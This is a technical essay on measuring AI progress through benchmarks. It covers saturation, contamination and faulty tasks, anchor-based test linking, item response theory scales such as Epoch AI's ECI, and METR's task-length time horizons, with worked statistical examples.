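$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}$$

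where $n$ is the number of questions. The index approaches 1 when the gap between the top five models is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more).

The "nearly half" finding is less certain than it sounds, because the exponent on $n$ is a judgment call. The usual formula for sampling error divides by $n$, while this one divides by its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. Suppose the top model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 91%. The index is 0.78 (high saturation), but with the usual formula it would be 0.007 (very low). In Akhtar and colleagues' own check, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, under the usual formula. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated was much more stable, with a correlation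 of 0.92.

The index also measures only how tightly the top models' scores cluster. If five top models were stuck at 30%, the formula would count the benchmark as saturated, although the paper's definition also requires scores near the benchmark's ceiling. The paper calls clustering at low scores stagnation, which a new kind of model might end.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five, although the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests and conclude that privacy alone is not enough to prevent saturation. However, their sample had only four private benchmarks, so it can't rule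 out a substantial benefit.

### Contamination and faulty tasks

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. If a model could solve 60% of a test without memorisation, memorising a random tenth of the answers would raise its score to about 64%. Contamination tends to steepen a trend, because published questions have more time to spread before developers train later models. Faulty tasks usually flatten the top of a trend, because they reject correct answers and so lower the highest possible score.

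SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark based on real software bugs, has both problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training.

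Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug but never happened to pass a flawed test would score about 84%, or less if the 362 unaudited tasks have faults too. Higher scores could reflect luck or memory of the specific fix a test expects. Analysts with per-task results can remove the faulty tasks, but contamination is harder to undo because outsiders rarely know which tasks a model has seen. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, so new scores should not extend the old series.

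Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a large enough change to matter when comparing new scores with earlier ones. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original set. Under that assumption, dividing the old scores by 0.62 gives a rough estimate of what they would have been without the faults.

| | Original score | Rescaled score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
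|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, July 2025 | 6.25% | 10.1% | −2.71 | −2.19 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 39.6% | 63.9% | −0.42 | 0.57 |

The gain in log-odds between these models is about a fifth larger after rescaling. A straight line through the rescaled log-odds predicts about 86% for early September, compared with 64% on the original scale and an actual score of 97.6%. This suggests that faulty problems explain much of the apparent jump, although the assumption that all 19 were unsolvable is extreme. As a small check, rescaling GPT-5 Pro's original 12.5% gives 20.2%, close to the 19.5% it scored when Epoch AI reran it on the corrected test. The match could easily be luck, since one problem is worth more than 2 points.

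Statistical screening can find some faults without an expert reading every task. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that success on a sound task should not fall as ability rises. It simulates many sets of results that follow this rule and flags a task for review if its real results would be rare among the simulated ones. The method would miss a task whose answer key is so wrong that every model fails, because a success rate that stays at zero is consistent with the rule. OpenAI's audits of frequently failed tasks would catch that task but might miss a test that accepts wrong answers.

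### Linking an old test to a new one

When a new test replaces an old one, analysts can connect the two series with anchors. An anchor is a model or task measured on both versions. With models as anchors, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose models that cover the whole range of old scores and come from several developers. A group of similar models shows only whether the tests agree at one level.
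2. Measure every model on both versions, with the same harness and budget. Otherwise the link will include the effects of those changes.
3. Convert the scores with a function $g$, such as log-odds for percentages or a logarithm for time horizons, and fit a line:

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon$$

4. Read the slope $\beta$. If it is 1, the new test shifts every converted score by the same amount $\alpha$ and leaves rates of progress unchanged. If it is above 1, the same difference between models looks larger on the new test, so progress looks faster.

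Costa applied this to METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 and to the move from MMLU to a harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

| | METR 1.0 to 1.1 | MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Shared systems | 7 | 6 |
| Conversion | base-2 logarithm | log-odds |
| Slope (95% interval) | 1.206 (1.021–1.390) | 0.976 (0.793–1.159) |
| Smallest departure from 1 detectable with 80% power | 0.252 | 0.248 |
| Power to detect the observed departure | 63% | 6% |
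| Systems needed to detect a 10% departure | 31 | 23 |

The METR slope of 1.206 means that one doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. This fits the earlier finding that the time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell and GPT-5's rose when METR changed its tasks. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by the slope gives 137 days, close to METR's new estimate of 131. The interval for the slope gives a range of 119 to 162 days, so the link supports faster measured growth but does not establish precisely how much faster.

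When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result does not depend on any single system. But his method treats the old scores as exact, and random errors in them would tend to flatten the fitted line.

Whether MMLU-Pro appears to shift the MMLU scale or stretch it depends on how the scores are converted. The slope is 0.976 with log-odds and 1.043 with probit, a similar S-shaped conversion, but 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. A slope near 1 suggests a simple shift, and a larger one suggests stretching. Log-odds and probit are the more natural choices for bounded scores. MMLU-Pro also changes the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so it may measure a somewhat different ability, and even a slope of exactly 1 would not rule that out.

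### How many shared systems a link needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. It depends on the standard error of the slope:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{\sigma}{s_x \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scatter around the fitted line, $s_x$ is the spread of the anchors' old scores after conversion, and $n$ is the number of anchors. METR's seven systems give a standard error of about 0.072. With around 30 anchors, an effect must be about 2.9 standard errors from zero to give 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a departure of 0.10 therefore requires a standard error of about 0.034, a bit less than half the current value, so the number of anchors has to rise by a factor of about 4.4, from seven to 31. The same calculation gives 23 anchors for MMLU.

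These figures assume that the additional systems have the same scatter and spread as the original ones. If METR's anchors were twice as spread out on the logarithmic scale, about ten would be enough. METR re-estimated 14 models on its second set of tasks, so a larger link than Costa's may already be possible. With the same scatter and spread, 14 anchors could detect a departure of about 16%.

Failure to detect a departure is weak evidence that two versions match. The MMLU link had a 6% chance of detecting a departure as small as the one observed, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

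### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to rerun a fixed panel of older models whenever a test changes. Costa recommends including open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw. A panel of only open-weight models might not reach the top of the scale, so testers should also run the best closed models on both versions while those models are still available. Running 31 systems at $26,098 each, the cost of Astra's best Standard run, would come to about $809,000. *DeltaSelect* could save money by picking a fixed set of informative tasks that fits a budget. However, it was designed for comparing versions of coding agents, and tasks that separate today's models may not separate next year's.

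Fixed-parameter calibration, which Habba, Itzhak and colleagues describe in *Growing Pains*, avoids most reruns. Its anchors are questions instead of models. Researchers first estimate each question's properties, such as its difficulty, from the answers of many reference models. They then choose about 100 representative questions as anchors and freeze the estimates for them. When a new benchmark arrives, they estimate the properties of its questions while holding the anchors' properties fixed, which puts everything on the same scale. A new model then needs to answer only the anchor questions.

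Habba and colleagues simulated this with 395 models on six benchmarks and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchor questions per benchmark, predicted scores were within 2 to 3 points of the full results on average, and errors did not build up as benchmarks were added. At that size, calibration had a modest advantage over choosing questions at random. On the six benchmarks, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.94 with calibration and 0.91 with random questions. With 25 questions, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.82, respectively.

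However, the method became reliable on the six benchmarks only with roughly 100 reference models, far more than most studies of frontier models have. The simulation also used short questions, many of them multiple-choice, and did not test whether frozen estimates stay valid when much stronger models arrive. If a question leaks into training data, it can become easier relative to others, and freezing its difficulty would then make the leak look like higher ability. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, which fits each period separately and then aligns the periods through their shared questions, called anchors. It removes the worst-fitting tenth of anchors and repeats the process up to five times, so the anchors need to stay stable only as a group.

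Keeping test questions private makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from checking them. FrontierMath Tier 4 kept nearly all its problems private, and its corrected version took eleven months to appear. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so secrecy depends partly on that company keeping its promises.

Continually replacing test tasks gives them less time to leak, but people have to keep writing and checking new ones, and a harder batch can make models appear less able. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses the second problem by keeping a calibrated set of anchor tasks to which researchers can link new ones. It drops candidates that every reference model almost always passes or almost always fails, since those results provide little information about difficulty. As models improve, the remaining anchors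 will also become too easy, and researchers will have to link each set to the next, accumulating errors along the way. If each link has an independent error of 6% in its slope, about the size of METR's, four links have a combined error of about 12%.

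## Combining many benchmarks on one scale

Analysts can estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using all the available scores. This avoids the errors that build up along a chain when old tests are linked to new ones in pairs. The method comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. IRT estimates each test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each item, or test question, together from a table of who answered which items correctly.

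Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the ECI uses their approach. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also paid for the work, and its models appear in the data.

### The Rosetta Stone model

The model has one equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

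Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. This is the same logistic curve with a slope added, so a model should still score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, its slope is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow slope.

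Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The gaps don't prevent comparisons, because models that took several benchmarks connect the ones that did not. Suppose an older model and a newer one share no benchmark, but a third model took both of theirs, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2 per point:

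| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | no result |
| Connecting model | 73% | 27% |
| Newer model | no result | 50% |

The connecting model scores 73% on benchmark 1, so its capability is 5 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 27% on benchmark 2, so its capability is 5 points below that benchmark's difficulty. Benchmark 2 is therefore 10 points harder than benchmark 1. The older model's capability equals the difficulty of benchmark 1 and the newer model's equals that of benchmark 2, so the newer model is 10 points more capable.

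Errors in the connecting model's scores also affect the comparison between the other two models. If a better harness had raised its score on benchmark 2 from 27% to 50%, the measured gap between the other two would shrink to 5 points, even though neither had changed. Real data usually contain many connecting models, so one unusual score has less influence.

The example assumes the slopes are known. Estimating them requires at least two models tested on both benchmarks. If the two models differ by 1 in log-odds on the first benchmark and by 2 on the second, the second benchmark's slope must be twice the first's.

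To fit all the numbers at once, Ho and colleagues start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusts them to minimise

$$\sum_{(m,b)} \Big[s_{m,b} - \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)\Big]^2 + \text{penalty}$$

where $s_{m,b}$ is the observed score and the sum covers only the pairs that have one. The penalty discourages extreme parameter values, which a few odd scores could otherwise produce. There are 253 free parameters, so the fit has about five scores for each. It uses no release dates or training compute, which means that the equation does not force capability to rise over time.

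The scores can't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test of what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

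On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, has 2.65. The ratio of the two scores is meaningless because it depends on where the zero is set. The relative sizes of differences between scores don't depend on the zero or the unit, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, would still be about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 if either were changed.

### What ten points do to a score

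The same gain in capability can barely change a model's score on one benchmark and raise it substantially on another. In this illustrative example, a model's capability rises from 150 to 160, and both benchmarks have 100 independent questions and a slope of 0.2 per point.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Expected score at 150 | Expected score at 160 | Standard error of capability at 150 | Standard error of capability at 160 |
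|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 130 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 3.8 points | 10.1 points |
| Hard | 155 | 27% | 73% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

The last two columns show how precisely each benchmark alone would locate the model. They use the approximation

$$\mathrm{SE}(C) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $p$ the expected score. On the hard benchmark, the improvement is about nine times the standard error. On the easy one, a single wrong answer could hide it. A benchmark with a difficulty of 190 would be no better, since the model would most likely score zero both before and after.

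The scale therefore needs a steady supply of benchmarks near the frontier, but these have the least data. Few models do well on the newest tests, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

Real benchmarks also have different slopes. On the ECI, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. According to Epoch AI, a model needs about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same 10-point improvement could raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

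### How the public index differs

The ECI keeps the equation but changes the units and the statistical fit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places everything else relative to them. Neither score has any uncertainty, because both are fixed. If new results lowered the underlying estimate for GPT-5, its score would stay at 150 and most other models would appear to rise.

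The least-squares fit in the paper gives one best value per parameter. The ECI's Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for each, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an erratic benchmark has less influence. The assumed noise shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%:

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

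Here $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise when $\mu$ is 50%. When $\mu$ is 90%, the noise is 60% of its maximum.

To enter the ECI, a model needs four scores between 10% and 90%. This is stricter than the paper's rule, which counts benchmarks regardless of the scores on them. The ECI's rule excludes models whose results are nearly all at the floor or the ceiling, where the curve gives little information about capability. Once a model qualifies, the fit also uses its scores outside that range.

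Epoch AI warns that a new result can shift the ECI values of models whose own data have not changed, because it fits all models and benchmarks together. Comparisons should therefore use ECI values from the same edition, since mixing editions can create small apparent gains or losses that don't reflect real differences between models.

### The pace and current level of the frontier

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, in data from 2023 onwards. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To compare this rate with the ECI, one can line up the paper's estimates with the ECI's two fixed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 in the paper and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit is worth about 23.8 ECI points. The conversion agrees fairly well with the values in an early edition of the ECI from Epoch AI,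 which covered 147 models:

| Model | Paper's estimate | Converted to ECI points | Early ECI value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 126.7 | 126.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 136.5 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 141.2 | 140.7 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 145.9 |

The paper's rate converts to about 13 ECI points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16. This is close to Epoch AI's later figure of 14 a year since September 2024. Some agreement is expected because both figures come from largely the same method and data, but it shows that the change in statistical fit had little effect on the trend.

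Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5. In the early edition, GPT-5 was about 24 points above the original GPT-4. Astra's lead over GPT-5 is roughly 70% of that gap, but it took 13 months rather than 29. Extending the paper's rate from GPT-5's release predicts a score of 164 on Astra's release date. The interval around the rate gives a range of 162 to 167, with Astra's score at the top.

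The estimated pace depends somewhat on which data are included. Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping a random group of benchmarks each time, and the annual rate ranged from 0.43 to 0.64, with a median of 0.54. When they included the sparse results from before 2023, the rate fell to 0.42. They also used the scale to look for changes in pace and to estimate algorithmic progress.

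Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose scores developers advertise with benchmarks whose scores they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised set, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. The difference was not statistically significant, but with nine benchmarks in one set and ten in the other, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more heavily for benchmarks, in which case the ECI would understate how far those models lag behind closed ones.

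### One dimension or several

Every slope in the equation is positive, so a model with a higher $C$ than another should have a higher expected score on every benchmark. Under this equation, any reversal must be noise.

Some reversals are too regular for that explanation. In the early ECI data, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Llama 2 13B have nearly the same index, 104.2 and 105.4, but Qwen scored 66% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Llama scored 34%. Nearer the frontier, GPT-5 mini scored 20% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%, although Gemini's index was 2 points higher.

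Each company's models also seem to have distinct strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In 2025, Greg Burnham examined almost the same data for Epoch AI using principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most across models. Two components explained most of the variation. The first resembled the general index. The second, which he named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

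Multidimensional IRT replaces the single capability with several and weights them separately for each benchmark. In the usual version, a strong capability can compensate for a weak one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person, where skill at recognising voices can make up for a poor view of the face.

If abilities improve at different speeds, the measured pace of progress depends partly on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose coding ability rises by 20 points a year and vision by 8. An index that weights them equally rises by 14 points a year. If coding tests later make up three quarters of the weight, the index rises by 17 points a year, even though neither ability is improving faster than before.

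Adding people to the data makes the problem much more obvious. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and score near chance on the graduate science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four axes and includes nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models score above every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they have probably passed average people, but experts are still ahead.

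This version predicts left-out scores far better than a single axis does, which is good evidence that one dimension is too few when the data include humans. The exact axes are less certain, because only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and repeated fits without further assumptions settled on different axes. The fit became more stable after its builders assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption makes these axes less suitable for measuring trends, because it creates some of the upward slope for recent models with few scores.

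Ho and colleagues accept that capability has several dimensions but defend the single number as a useful simplification. On average, it explained 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40. It also tracked METR's time horizons, which were not among the paper's 38 benchmarks, better than most single tests. A general index is probably enough to judge whether frontier models in general have improved since last year. It could be misleading for narrower questions, such as whether they have become better at attacking computer networks.

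Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Adding more dimensions would not settle whether a point on any of these scales always represents the same amount of ability. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, each degree is the same increase in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale, and that claims about the size or acceleration of capability gains therefore lack a firm basis. A footballer who scores twice as many goals as another isn't necessarily twice as good. Similarly, a better benchmark score supports ranking one model above another, but not saying how much better it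 is.

The spacing between models on the ECI depends on the analyst's choice of a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. However, the size of some gains depends on which curve is used. Going from 73% to 96% is the same improvement as going from 27% to 50% on the straight line, but about 2.2 times as large on the logistic curve.

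Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with simple rankings of the models. His more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to separate current and upcoming models, so the tests change along with the models. Progress could slow while designers produced tests that were only slightly harder but separated models over ever narrower ranges of ability. The raw scores might then look much as they would under steady progress.

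Distinguishing these cases depends on the statistical model's assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve after shifting and stretching. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the AI models. Lewis adds that the 2024 speed-up, visible on both the ECI and METR's time horizons, could come from a distortion common to both measures.

According to Epoch AI, equal differences on the index should in theory represent equally impressive gains, although other things people care about need not rise at the same rate. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. But that theory is the logistic assumption, which Lewis disputes. A better defence is that the trend stays stable when Ho and colleagues drop random benchmarks. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few peculiar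 tests, though it can't rule out a bias that nearly all the tests share.

Lewis is right that the data do not establish equal intervals, and anyone who says that progress "doubled" is relying on the shape of the curve. His argument weakens the claim that capabilities have risen a long way since 2023 less, because that claim only requires ranking the models in order. Refitting the scale with several plausible curves and comparing the resulting trends would show how much claims about pace depend on the choice of curve.

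### Few models, many questions

IRT was developed around exams that thousands of people take, whereas AI researchers usually have many questions but few models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. It proposes to recover some precision by using both whether each answer was right and, where testers can see it, the probability the model assigned to that answer.

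Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods for item response theory (IRT) on simulated data, for which they knew the true abilities. They took realistic question properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks and generated results under three common IRT models, testing the methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. The faster methods could, but they sometimes ranked AI models unreliably and misestimated the questions' properties when there were few AI models or when the distribution of abilities was far from a bell curve.

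The abilities of AI models rarely follow a bell curve, since companies release models in families and competitors aim for similar levels. Fifty models descended from one open-weight model also probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so they provide much less information about question difficulty than fifty independent models would.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated question difficulties from only 12 models, then repeated the fit with each model removed in turn. The estimates were stable whichever model was missing. However, they could still be wrong if the whole group were unrepresentative, because each refit used 11 of the same 12 models.

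The ECI is less exposed to the problem that Jiang and colleagues describe, because it has 264 models and only 59 benchmarks, the reverse of the usual imbalance. Its weakness comes from using averages. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would give it roughly twice the weight, although the questions would be the same. A fit to individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks publish only averages. (Researchers also apply question-level IRT to safety tests, with 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026).)

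### Other ways to build a scale

The ECI inherits the test conditions of its sources, whereas a tester that runs every model itself can control them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It used IRT with fixed harnesses and also compared costs. Reporting cost separately keeps a low price from being mistaken for greater capability.

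Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, went further and tested every model on every question. Their Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD) contains the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks, about 7 million answers in total. They ran all the tests in one framework.

They then asked how few questions they needed to predict a new model's results. In each of 20 trials, they fitted a multidimensional IRT model to 55 of the models and used it to test the other ten, choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. With a single ability, the most informative question is a steep one that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. With several abilities, the procedure favours questions whose answers would most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions.

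After 16 questions, the predicted scores on 112 tasks that the new model had not attempted were off by less than 7 points on average. After 128 questions, the error was still between 5 and 6 points, so the first 16 provided most of the information. Some questions use far more tokens than others, and when the procedure accounted for length, it reached the same 7-point accuracy with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

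This method could make it affordable to retest old models whenever a benchmark changes. But an error of several points is too large to separate models with similar scores, and the main analysis left out reasoning models, which now make up the frontier. Krumdick and colleagues also split the models at random, so the method was fitted to models from the same period as each test model. A tougher check for tracking progress over time would fit the method to older models and test it on later, stronger ones.

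All these scales infer difficulty from models' results, whereas ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the framework in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rates what each question demands. It has 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention, volume of work and several kinds of knowledge. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each dimension, using written descriptions of each level, starting at 0, and people checked a sample of the ratings. On spatial and physical reasoning, for instance, copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, and picturing where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3.

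To score a model on one dimension, ADeLe takes the questions for which no other dimension has a higher level. It fits a logistic curve of success against level, and the model's score is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Adding another model doesn't change the question ratings, so existing scores stay the same. This is an advantage over the ECI for a series that people want to extend for years. Each level also has a written description, which explains what a score means.

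ADeLe's scores could change if a different language model rated the questions. The first version covers only text, without tools or long practical tasks, and has no questions above level 5. The best models have passed that level on every dimension, so their scores are extrapolated from questions that are too easy for them. A model can also lose credit on one dimension because of a weakness in another. For example, a model that is strong in mathematics but knows no biology will fail a question that demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology, and ADeLe will count the failure against its mathematics score.

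The levels are also not guaranteed to be equally spaced. On most of the knowledge dimensions, levels 3, 4 and 5 stand for high school, undergraduate and graduate study, and there is no evidence that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The volume dimension has a stronger basis for equal spacing, because each step above its lowest levels means that a competent person would need about ten times as long.

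## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR measures the length of each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, which gives capability a unit that people already understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work on its own, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

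Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the resulting chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) trace the general idea to educational testing, where the Lexile Framework similarly ties reading ability to an outside measure.

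### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human working time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

A one-minute task might be to find a simple fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

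METR then timed skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On SWAA, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, but on the two collections of longer tasks, 286 of 558 did. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

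Each model attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks give a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, so METR set a pass mark for them at roughly human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Pass marks can also cause problems. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that researchers documented cases in January 2026 where agents lost credit for aiming at the score named in their instructions.

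The next step is to fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the task's human working time, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve from item response theory, except that difficulty is based on human working time instead of the models' results. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change earlier models' horizons, though it can change their ECI scores.

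METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. Each task's weight is one over the square root of the family's size, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeating the analysis on 10,000 datasets created by randomly redrawing task families, then tasks, then runs. A draw with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so the errors are highly correlated between models, and the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

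Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ

On the original tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Together, these two numbers determine the slope of the model's curve. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.386, and 289 minutes is 3.42 doublings of 27 minutes, so

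$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.8/0.2)}{\log_2(289/27)} = \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.405$$

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.4. That is a gentle slope, so a task has to be much shorter before success rises from 50% to 80%. The general relationship is

$$\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}} = 2^{1.386/\beta}$$

For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about 11. Its curve also gives predictions for other task lengths:

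| Human working time | 4 min | 27 min | 1 hour | 4 h 49 min | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 92% | 80% | 71% | 50% | 43% | 33% | 25% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. The flatter curve for Opus 4.5 may be partly noise. Researchers at METR found that using one slope for all models predicted left-out results better than fitting a separate slope for each, and Nguyen and Fithian replicated the finding. With a shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons would be the same for every model.

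*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler relationship between success and task length, in which a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a human. Success would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gaps between the two horizons are wider. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, so a model fails some short ones and completes some long ones.

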